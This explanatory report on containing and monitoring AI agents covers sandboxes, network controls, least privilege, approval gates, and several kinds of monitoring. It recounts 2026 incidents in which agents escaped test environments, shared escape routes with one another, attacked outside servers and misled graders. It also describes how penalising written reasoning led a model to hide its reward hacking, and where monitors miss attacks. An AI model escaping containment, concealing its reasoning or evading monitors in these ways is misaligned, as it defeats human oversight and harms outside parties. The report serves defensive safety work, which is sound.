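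Hacking tests are the extreme case. Almost everything the agent is supposed to do in them looks like an attack, which is one reason testers usually switch the classifiers off. This leaves them off in the kind of work where an agent is most likely to have both the skill and the opportunity to break into a stranger's system.

### What the formal results prove

Better classifiers can reduce both misses and false alarms, but there may be a limit to how far they can go. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that there is one for at least some models. Their main theorem starts from any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. It shows that there could be a model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent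 ones. In terms of rates,

|P(block | harmful prompt) − P(block | innocent prompt)| ≤ ε,

where P stands for probability and ε is negligibly small. If such a filter blocked 0.1% of innocent prompts, it would catch only about 0.1% of the harmful ones. It could catch more only by blocking more of everything.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can seal quickly but that nobody can open without doing a certain amount of computation. Good candidates exist, but their security rests on unproven assumptions. The proof also requires the filter to be faster than the model, so that the model has enough time to open the puzzle and the filter does not. This requirement is reasonable in practice, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the same worries about its own behaviour.

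According to a second theorem, for any model there could be another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter could tell apart from the first model's outputs, even with more computing time than the model. The theorem assumes that the filter cannot consult the standard directly, so it applies only where harm is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

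The theorems establish that such models could exist, though Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorems do not show that current models are like this or predict how often real filters fail. Attack tests are better evidence of the failure rate. The theorems also apply only to filters that cannot access the model's internals. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers read the model's internal activations, so the theorems neither rule out that approach nor show that it will work. The paper's broader conclusion, that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement, is more philosophical than anything it proves.

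The example of the two identical commands gives a similar result for agents without cryptography. If a filter has no information about whether a command was permitted, more computing power won't let it work that out.

### What a filter can be relied on to do

Filters are most dependable when the job never requires the content they block. Agents that sort invoices for an office never need to attack a server, so a hacking classifier would cause few false alarms there. If one of those agents did start attacking another company, Anthropic's replay suggests that the classifier would end the session early. The filter should also stop most people who ask the agent for help with an attack, and the rest would have to work much harder to get it.

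None of this would keep the agent out of the payroll folder. Someone has to decide which folders it may open and enforce that decision with something other than a content filter. Anthropic similarly believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

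## How can an agent's reach be limited from outside?

Suppose the office manager asks an agent to correct the addresses of 2,000 customers in the company's database, using a spreadsheet of returned post, and to merge any duplicate records it finds. Ordinary software around the model can limit what the agent does. These limits hold whether the agent misunderstands the job or knowingly goes beyond it, but each one covers only certain actions, and someone has to set it up correctly.

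### Sandboxes

The simplest place to run the agent's commands is the manager's own laptop. The commands would run directly on the laptop's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and hardware. The agent could open everything she can, including her email and the payroll.

A container is a light form of sandbox. The Stack explains that on Linux, a container hides other files, programs and networks from whatever runs inside it, limits the processor time and memory available, and can block some requests to the kernel. An agent inside one could work on the spreadsheet without being able to see the payroll. However, iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* says "Containers don't contain". All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so an agent that found a flaw in the kernel might get out.

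A virtual machine separates the agent further. It behaves like a whole computer with its own kernel, so an agent that took over that kernel would still have to defeat the software running the virtual machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a second virtual machine, which the hardware keeps apart from the agent's, to handle all of the agent's network and storage requests. The second machine would still protect the passwords and enforce the rules even if the agent took full control of its own machine. The design requires changes to firmware and to both kernels, so an ordinary office could not simply install it.

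A stronger sandbox protects the laptop but not the customer database, because the agent's job is to change the database and the manager has to give it access. *AgentWall* (2026) points out that sandboxes do not assess whether a particular command suits the task. An agent in a perfect sandbox could still replace 2,000 correct addresses with wrong ones.

### Network access

Most computers can contact any address on the internet. If the office denies network access by default, a firewall blocks every outgoing connection except those on a short allowlist. The database agent needs to reach the database and the service that runs its model. With only those two on the list, it could not upload the customer records to a file-sharing site or attack a stranger's server.

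The firewall has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. Otherwise, an agent that gained control of its own machine could add to the list of permitted connections. Even a well-placed firewall cannot prevent harm done through a permitted connection, including, in this case, any harm the agent might do to the database.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its job requires. The agent's account could read names and read or change addresses, but not read card numbers or delete records. The database enforces these limits, so a command to delete the customer table would return an error.

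Few organisations manage permissions this tightly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *Back to the Future* (2026) that companies tend to grant access by broad job role and that permissions accumulate over time. An employee may never notice most of what she could open, but an agent that tries many routes to a goal is more likely to find and use the excess permissions.

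Least privilege also depends on the system the agent acts on. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an agent that tested a way to interfere with other people's gym reservations. It tried the method on the first person on the waiting list and reported that "it actually went through". The Coalition treats this as a failure of authority rather than containment. A sandbox would not have helped, because the gym's system accepted the request.

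### Credentials

The agent needs credentials to log in to the database. The manager could give it her own password, which NIST says has quickly become common. The agent would then have all her permissions, and the database's records would attribute everything it did to her. Giving the agent its own identity, linked to hers, keeps its permissions separate and shows who was responsible.

Many agents carry an API key, a string of characters that lets one program use another. A key often stays valid for a long time and does not prove who is using it, so anyone who finds a copy can use it. An office could instead give its agent a token that works for 15 minutes and gives access only to customer addresses. If the agent left the token in a log file, it would probably expire before anyone found it. Some systems also tie a token to a secret held by the program that requested it, so a copy does not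 work elsewhere.

An agent can use a database during a job without holding the password. It can send its request to a credential proxy, a small program outside the sandbox that adds the password and passes the request on. The agent then cannot copy the password, keep it for later or give it to another agent. *AgentKernel* (2026) lists one current sandbox tool with this feature.

OpenAI's package server shows why credentials should not be shared. According to OpenAI, many of its research workloads used the same login for that server. The shared login let agents leave files for one another, so they were able to build the first message board in May without having to break anything.

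### Fixed rules for tool calls

A harness can also check each tool call against a written rule before carrying it out. For the database job, the rule might allow only the tool that updates an address, only for customers in the spreadsheet, and at most 200 times an hour. Since no AI model makes the decision, the same call always gets the same answer, and the agent can't change it with a persuasive explanation.

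Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, tested such a gate on a simulated agent that processed claims for government benefits. The gate blocked tools that were not on its approved list, files outside permitted folders and calls above a rate limit. All 100 malicious prompts made the agent overstep without the gate, and none did with it. Each check took about 0.13 milliseconds. The prompts asked for the kinds of action that the gate's rules covered, so the result is good evidence that the rules worked as written, but weak evidence that they covered everything.

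It may be possible to prove that a gate can't be bypassed. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes this for agent frameworks, the ready-made code from which developers build harnesses. Frameworks are conventional software, so a mathematical proof can cover every action a model might request, however capable the model is. The study applied the method to a deliberately minimal framework. Even there, a proof establishes only that the software enforces its rule, and a rule that lets the agent change any address still lets it ruin all of them.

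Fixed rules have two other weaknesses, according to *LACUNA* (2026). First, they can specify which records an agent may use but cannot control where information goes within a permitted operation. For example, the agent might copy one customer's address into another customer's record using only permitted actions. Second, a rule that stops a script partway through can leave data in an inconsistent state. Databases usually prevent this by grouping related changes so that either all take effect or none do.

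### Approval for irreversible actions

The agent may need to take some actions that are hard to undo, such as merging two customers' records. The manager can require approval for these, so that the harness pauses until she has looked at the request. She can also make some actions reversible. For example, a recent backup would let her undo a bad merge, but not unsend an email to the customers.

NIST warns that asking for approval too often can cause consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" without thinking to keep the work moving. At ten seconds per approval, the manager would need about five and a half hours to approve changes to all 2,000 addresses, but only about seven minutes to approve 40 merges. She could also approve a plan for the whole job in advance, if something then kept the agent to it.

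An approval gate is useful only if nothing irreversible happens while the person decides. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks. Five could pause an action for approval, but in all five, another action planned for the same step could go ahead during the pause. For example, while a manager reads a request to merge two customer records, the agent might email both customers to say that it has merged them. If the manager then refused the merge, the email would already have been sent.

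When Khan ran real models on tasks in these frameworks, an action leaked this way in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. Cancelling a run was also unreliable, since some actions took effect after the framework reported that the run was over.

Khan then built a gate, outside the frameworks, that holds every action until someone has decided whether to allow it. The gate blocked all the failures found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. However, it works only if every action must pass through it, because an agent with a second route to the database would avoid it.

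### Why isolation fails

Misconfiguration seems to be the most common problem. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case of an agent breaking through its sandbox software to reach outside systems. It did find several mistakes in how staff had set up sandboxes, which models had used without compromising anything outside. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly found that most agents in the cases it reviewed had used network access that someone had granted deliberately or left open by accident.

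A correct configuration may not stay correct. OpenAI points out that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open an unintended gap. For example, the manager might seal the agent's environment on Monday, and a colleague might reopen it on Thursday while fixing a printer.

Shared services can also undo a network restriction, because an agent may be able to use the network access of any system on its allowlist. OpenAI's package server had internet access so that it could fetch software, and the agents got it to send requests for them. The office could have the same problem if its database server can load files from the web.

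Unknown software flaws are harder to deal with because nobody can fix a flaw before finding it. On July 9, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls then blocked its attempt to reach the internet, but it got out soon afterwards through another flaw in the package server. The network controls worked as intended but did not cover the server's own connection.

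### Several independent layers

OpenAI concluded that organisations should not trust any single control to hold and need several overlapping, independent ones. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents and also concludes that no single patch would have dealt with them.

A simple calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose an agent can get past each of three layers in one run in 100. If the layers fail independently, it gets past all three in

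0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one run in a million. Across 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape would be about 1%. Now suppose that all three layers trust the same administrator password, and that an agent finds it in one run in 1,000. The chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs rises to more than 99.99%. Adding a fourth layer that trusted the same password would hardly help.

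The 10,000 runs may not be independent either. In July, agents that found a way out posted it for others to use, so one success made the next much more likely. Keeping agents from communicating is therefore part of containing them.

For the database job, the office could use a virtual machine, a separate firewall, a narrow account and a backup that the agent cannot reach. An agent that broke out of the virtual machine would still face the firewall, and one that misused its account could change addresses but not destroy the backup. Someone also has to notice when one of these layers fails, or the agent can work on the next one undisturbed. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that detection of such failures has not kept pace with what agents can do.

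### What changed after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to run the agent, by default, in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model, and the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox. Testers must verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation.

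Before a test begins, testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle. Anthropic also asks for clear limits in the prompt and live monitoring.

Checking that the environment was cut off from the internet would probably have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, since someone had mistakenly left a connection open in each. Checking that the task was solvable would have helped less, because a check at the start would have missed two problems that developed afterward. In one of the three incidents, the target shut down after 24 hours. In the January incident, which Anthropic found later, the agent made its own target unreachable during the run.

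OpenAI is making high-risk code run in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider computing cluster. This code may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, which addresses the weakness the package server exposed. It uses its own models to search for remaining gaps.

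The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents open internet access. It is now adding to its hacking tests the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations. Staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI says that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and accepts that it had not revisited the risk quickly enough as models improved.

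All of this comes from the organisations' own accounts of what they have done or plan to do. The organisations have identified weaknesses worth fixing, but the only way to find out how well the new limits hold is to try to break them.

### The cost in usefulness

An agent with no internet access cannot look up a missing postcode. The manager could add the post office's website to the allowlist or download its address file beforehand, but only if she knew in advance that the agent would need it. Each limit can hinder useful work in this way. An account with narrow permissions may stop the agent from correcting an obvious mistake in a phone number, and an approval gate leaves it waiting while she is at lunch.

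The checks themselves add almost no delay, judging by Hossain and Khan's figures. The demand on staff time is much greater. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, most of it before the July incidents, and paused most new product features. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its systems, and reported in late August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It described the cost and the delay to its research as significant.

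These burdens come from protecting whole research networks from highly capable agents that are sometimes instructed to hack. The office can protect its database with far less effort, because the job is narrow and someone can list nearly everything it needs. An agent that has to investigate an unfamiliar problem is harder to confine without making it useless, since nobody knows in advance which systems it will need.

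### Do agent frameworks provide these limits?

Many companies build agents from existing frameworks and may assume that these come with basic limits. Hossain and colleagues audited three frameworks (LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK) for six kinds of protection, including a gate on tool calls, limited permissions for each session and checks on what an agent writes to its memory. None had any of the six switched on by default.

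| Framework | Available if a developer sets it up | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 5 | 1 |
| LangChain | 4 | 2 |
| AutoGPT | 1 | 5 |

The audit recorded whether each protection existed, not how well it worked. Some gaps also matter less than others. For example, OpenAI's framework lacked only the memory check, and it has no built-in memory to check.

The gap can be serious when an agent does keep a memory. Hossain and colleagues planted one false note in the benefits agent's memory, telling it to refuse low-income applicants from a particular region. The agent then wrongly refused every eligible applicant it handled from that region. This happened with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and a much smaller model. A fixed check on what entered the memory stopped the attack.

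*Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects flagged 617 possible security problems and rated 269 of them critical. Only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence group, so the true number may be much lower. Neither study measured how companies configure agents in practice, and a careful developer could add most of the missing limits. But a small office that installs a framework and keeps the default settings may have few of the limits described here.

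Some suppliers are trying to make external limits on agents easier to adopt. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines limits on a running agent with optional hardware that monitors the agent's identity and access, as Jadhav (2026) describes in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*.

### Standards for identity and permission

In February 2026, the US government began work on common rules through NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST produces voluntary guidelines, supports open protocols that let agents work together, and researches how agents can prove their identity. The field was at an early stage, and a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), asked the public how AI agents differ from other software agents and how a company should identify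 them.

NIST's August article, which draws on the replies, recommends building on existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE gives each piece of software an identity that others can verify. Newer extensions describe permissions in more detail or reduce them each time one agent passes work to another. The office could already use the older standards to give its agent a separate identity and a short-lived token that grants limited access.

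NIST has also finalised guidance on issuing, checking and revoking tokens, though Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, describes it as general advice for government agencies and cloud providers. Many other bodies are writing standards that affect agents, including the W3C and the IETF, which are responsible for web and internet protocols. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds that these two groups directly duplicate each other's work less than one might expect.

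*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for such tests. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI's experience in July supports this, as agents reached the internet again the day after the company restarted its tests.

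Standards are furthest behind where no single party controls both the agent and the system it uses. The manager can give her agent its own identity because the company runs the database. If a customer gives her agent the password to her account on the company's website, the website may be unable to tell the two apart, and so cannot give the agent narrower permissions. NIST says that work on linking an agent's credentials to its user's identity is still at an early stage, and expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy to use.

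## How can an agent be watched while it works?

Suppose the agent correcting customer addresses misreads the spreadsheet and gives 300 customers the same street address. It has permission to make all of those changes, so neither the sandbox nor its limited account permissions will stop it. The manager will learn of the mistake only if a person or program is monitoring the work.

People cannot read thousands of actions a day, so developers now commonly have another AI model do it. This monitoring takes four forms. Action review checks each proposed action before the harness carries it out. Trajectory monitoring judges the run as a whole while it continues. Chain-of-thought monitoring reads the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. Transcript review searches the stored record after the run.

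| Form of monitoring | What it could pick up in the address job | When it could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Action review | One odd-looking change to one address | Before that change |
| Trajectory monitoring | Dozens of customers moving to one street | Partway through, after some wrong changes |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | A remark that the spreadsheet's columns do not line up | Possibly before the first wrong change |
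| Transcript review | The whole pattern and how it began | After the run, when the manager can still restore a backup |

Real systems mix these forms. The chain-of-thought monitors at OpenAI, for example, also examine tool calls and sequences of activity.

### Checking each action before it runs

The action reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode evaluates every tool call that no explicit rule allows. If the call matches a blocking rule, the harness does not run it. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code asks the user whether to continue.

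Anthropic ran the records of three of its 2026 incidents through this reviewer. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic says the last figure is low probably because that model's run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the reviewer is instructed not to block actions that such exercises are meant to involve.

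That exemption is reasonable, since without it the reviewer would obstruct most legitimate security tests. But a reviewer can apply it properly only if it is given the limits of the exercise, which these prompts did not include. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of each exercise, and to have the monitors alert a person and end the run if the agent goes outside that scope.

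A rough calculation shows how much the difference between 66% and 7% matters. If the reviewer denies each action independently with probability p, the average number of actions before three denials in a row is

(1 − p³) / ((1 − p)p³).

This comes to about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the internal model. The internal model took about 470 actions between first turning to machines near its target and backing away from a company it recognised as real. The user would probably have received no questions in that time, though real denials tend to cluster, so the first question would come sooner.

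Even a 7% denial rate could have been enough if every denial had alerted someone. If the denials had been spread evenly, there would have been about 33 over those 470 actions. But the reviewer also blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent taking 2,000 actions a day would send its user about eight needless alerts daily.

The reviewer's effectiveness also depends on what the agent does after a denial. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and the reviewer blocked it again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The internal model rarely tried to continue the attack, so the reviewer's weakness in that case was in recognising the attack. Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped the other two models.

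OpenAI's equivalent, auto-review, checks only tool calls that need elevated permissions, and either blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tested. That is a good result for a single agent, but less reassuring for 1,200 agents with a shared message board, because an agent whose action got through could show all the others a way in.

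Since July, Anthropic has added a stricter classifier to monitor its own tests. It looks for an agent probing or escaping its environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, whereas auto mode lets the agent carry on. Anthropic reports that this kind of monitor reliably catches the behaviour in its past incidents, but it built the monitor after seeing those incidents, so new ones will be a harder test.

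### Judging the whole run

An action reviewer could approve each of the 300 address changes, because there is nothing wrong with a customer living on that street. A trajectory monitor can compare the changes with one another and with the manager's request.

OpenAI built a monitor for its long-running model after the model found ways past checks on single actions. The monitor reviews the run as it develops, looking for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm was false, the user can let the agent continue, and the only loss is the time spent checking.

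OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures with its new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity, but it gives no counts. It also warns that the model would not necessarily attempt the same thing twice, and that OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. If nothing bad happens in a replay, the monitor may have worked, or the agent may have behaved better that time.

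The replay also drew on the failures that had prompted OpenAI to build the safeguards, so it is good evidence that the safeguards address known problems but weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI also had evidence from live use, where it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

Trajectory monitoring has two built-in limits. First, a pattern takes time to appear, so the monitor may need to see 20 or 30 wrong addresses before it detects a problem. This delay is acceptable when the manager can restore a backup, but not when the agent is sending emails. Second, a run lasting several days may not fit in the monitor's context window, so the monitor, like the agent, may have to work from summaries that leave out an important detail.

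### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent that opens an old settings file may be checking a date format or looking for a password. Its reasoning before the action may show which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack left plenty of evidence that such a monitor could find. One described what they were doing as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". Some tried to mislead the automated grader about how they had obtained the flag, and OpenAI says they were highly explicit about this in their reasoning. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

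OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors before the attack, but was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first ran code there on July 11, so the alert would have come by about July 10, while the agents were still finding and sharing credentials. Staff could then have stopped the runs before any outside servers were involved, or at least before most of the damage.

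OpenAI worked this out after the attack, using monitors it had since expanded. In its wider review of past runs, it also used hindsight to improve its detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. The monitors that existed in early July might have done worse. An alert would also have helped only if someone had understood what it meant, and an internal team had already noticed the message board in late May without triggering a full response. Still, the agents described unauthorised activity so openly that even a mediocre monitor would plausibly have found something.

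*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluations, compared a range of leading models and found most of them fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, so a developer could replace a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model would perform about as well and be easier to monitor, but it would need more computing power overall. Giving a weak monitor more time to reason also helped it monitor a stronger agent.

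### Ninety true alerts and 10,000 false ones

Detecting misbehaviour in a run already under suspicion is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions of runs. For this reason, Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that chain-of-thought monitoring offers little practical protection.

Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would raise

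0.9 × 100 = 90 true alerts and 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Even though the monitor classifies about 99.9% of sessions correctly, only about one alert in 112 would point to a harmful session. If a person needed five minutes to review each alert, finding 90 harmful sessions would take about 840 hours.

A second stage makes the task manageable. Suppose a slower, more careful monitor rereads only the flagged sessions, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and dismisses 99% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so nearly half of the alerts that reach a person are real. However, the second stage misses nine harmful sessions, in addition to the ten missed by the first.

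The second stage can't catch harmful sessions that the first stage missed, which is a reason to make the first stage less selective. If the first stage caught 99 of the 100 harmful sessions but also flagged 2% of the harmless ones, about 200,000 sessions would reach the second stage. With the same second stage as before, people would get 89 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones. The company would catch eight more harmful sessions but have much more work to do, and might then want a third stage.

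These figures assume that the second stage is as accurate on flagged sessions as on any others. It is probably less accurate, because the harmless sessions that the first stage flags are the ones that look most like attacks. A second stage that only repeated the first stage's test would dismiss almost none of them, so it has to use additional information, such as the full record or a list of what the agent was permitted to do.

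Küsters is right that a good detection rate is not enough to make an alarm usable. But this does not show that such monitoring offers little protection, because the number of false alarms depends heavily on how a company arranges the stages. Harm on the scale of the Hugging Face attack is also easier to detect than the example suggests, because the attack involved hundreds of agents over several days and a monitor needed to catch only one of them early.

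### Searching transcripts afterwards

Transcript review comes too late to change the run it examines, but it can identify people the agent harmed, uncover causes and show which live monitors need improvement. Before July, Anthropic relied on it for most of its evaluations. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts. A sample can show roughly how often a common fault occurs, but it will usually miss a fault that occurs once in 20,000 runs.

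Anthropic used two-stage review to search roughly 481 million transcripts from security research, other evaluations, training environments and sub-agents. It first scanned all of them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that the scan flagged. An earlier, smaller search had missed the January incident because it let AI agents decide where to look.

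The first stage reduced the amount of expensive reading about 52-fold. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check on the method. Those incidents comprised seven runs, about one in every 69 million transcripts searched, so a sample of any practical size would probably have missed them. The search covered only one kind of failure. An agent that damaged something inside Anthropic's own network, without any trace of an outside address, could have passed the first stage unnoticed.

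Anthropic also has a general-purpose offline monitor that reads records of its internal agents, mainly to look for sabotage. A prompted Claude Opus 4.8 flags suspicious records, and a second stage filters those flags. In a test on the three incidents, the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. It would also have flagged the internal model's run, but probably only because the agent noticed and wrote about the harm it was causing. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because a monitor can misunderstand the situation in the same way as the agent.

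The result for the internal model supports monitoring an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, because it was hard to tell from the actions alone that anyone outside the exercise had been harmed. Anthropic has since added another offline classifier for incidents like these and plans to make the general monitor more robust.

Any reviewer of this kind needs its error rates checked. For its study of cheating, UK AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The test shows roughly how much cheating the monitor misses, if the undiscovered cases resemble the ones people found. If agents cheat in ways that neither people nor the monitor recognise, the monitor will miss more than the test indicates.

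The other weakness is delay. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. A company could shorten that delay by reviewing every transcript within a day, and the remaining obstacle would be mostly cost.

### What monitoring costs, and what it covers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a good deal between kinds of work. By comparison, Anthropic's filter for weapons-related requests adds about 1%.

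Monitoring an agent in stages reduces the computing power needed. OpenAI's least compute-intensive detectors inspect the model's internal activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These investigators use progressively more computing power to examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection, and staff must then decide whether to pause the work.

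An alert within 30 minutes is quick by the standards of most security teams. In July, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling groups of machines, so such an alert would have left most of that time to respond. But it would come far too late to stop a single destructive command, which only action review or a limit on access could prevent.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers and did not disclose what share of its total computing it now monitors. Without that share, outsiders cannot work out how much the monitoring adds to OpenAI's total computing. A developer with thinner margins might monitor only its riskiest work, and would have to guess correctly which work that is.

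OpenAI had made such a guess before July. It concentrated its monitoring on training runs and internal coding agents, which it considered the highest risk, and left out the hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute was not monitoring its agents at all during its own July test. In most of the summer's incidents, the immediate problem was that no suitable monitor was running. Extending existing monitors to more runs may therefore prevent more harm in the short term than making them more accurate.

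OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra models, the rule covers every use of tools. OpenAI has also extended misalignment monitoring to customers' tool-using work with GPT-6 Astra, which it says takes significant computing power. Agents should also be unable to alter their monitoring, and OpenAI plans to automatically terminate any category of work that cannot show it is adequately monitored, Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

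A small office has an easier task than OpenAI. It could have a second model compare the agent's changes with the spreadsheet after every 50 customers, and pause the run if more than a few do not match. For this job, an ordinary program could do much of the checking at almost no cost, because the spreadsheet largely determines the right answers. Monitoring becomes expensive when nobody can specify good work in advance.

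### Why developers avoid penalising written reasoning

Developers try hard not to lower an agent's reward in training for writing a plan to cheat, even when a monitor can spot the plan. The penalty may teach the agent to leave the plan out and cheat anyway.

Take again a training task with no honest solution, where only a successful cheat earns the reward of 1. Now suppose that the grader subtracts a penalty c, greater than zero, whenever the reasoning mentions the cheat:

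- honest attempt: 0
- cheating and writing about it: 1 − c
- cheating without writing about it: 1

A penalty greater than 1 gives open cheating a lower reward than honest failure, but silent cheating still gets the highest reward, however large the penalty is. Reinforcement learning would therefore tend to push the model towards cheating silently.

The example assumes that the model can cheat without writing anything about it. But a complicated cheat may take so many steps that the model has to work them out in writing, and the penalty could then discourage the cheating. On tasks that do have an honest solution, the penalty might also push the model towards that solution. Experiments are needed to show how models respond in practice, and an accident at Google provided some evidence.

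In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Its figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

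During that run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. This drop is misleading on its own, because features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen slightly, from about 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the model's words would therefore have shown a small drop in hacking when the total had risen.

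Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write about hacking less. The evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking is weaker, since models often learn to exploit flawed tasks during training anyway. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model.

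Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. It found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, and traced the cause to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments. This was one reason it froze changes to those environments for about a month in April. It has since added technical measures to make a recurrence less likely. Keeping the reasoning from graders is evidently harder than adopting a policy against showing it to them, because a large training run combines many tasks and graders written by different people.

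The same concern applies to monitors that block actions during training. If a blocked action lowers an agent's score, training may reward agents for actions that the monitor does not detect. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training environments to avoid giving models a reason to evade it.

Developers can still use what a monitor finds during training. If the reasoning shows that an agent has found a flaw in a task, they can repair or remove the task. This removes the reward for cheating without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself. It takes more work than a penalty because someone has to find and fix each flaw.

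### Is monitoring getting harder?

UK AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Monitorability depends partly on the model, so a developer can reduce it by changing the model, even if the monitor stays the same.

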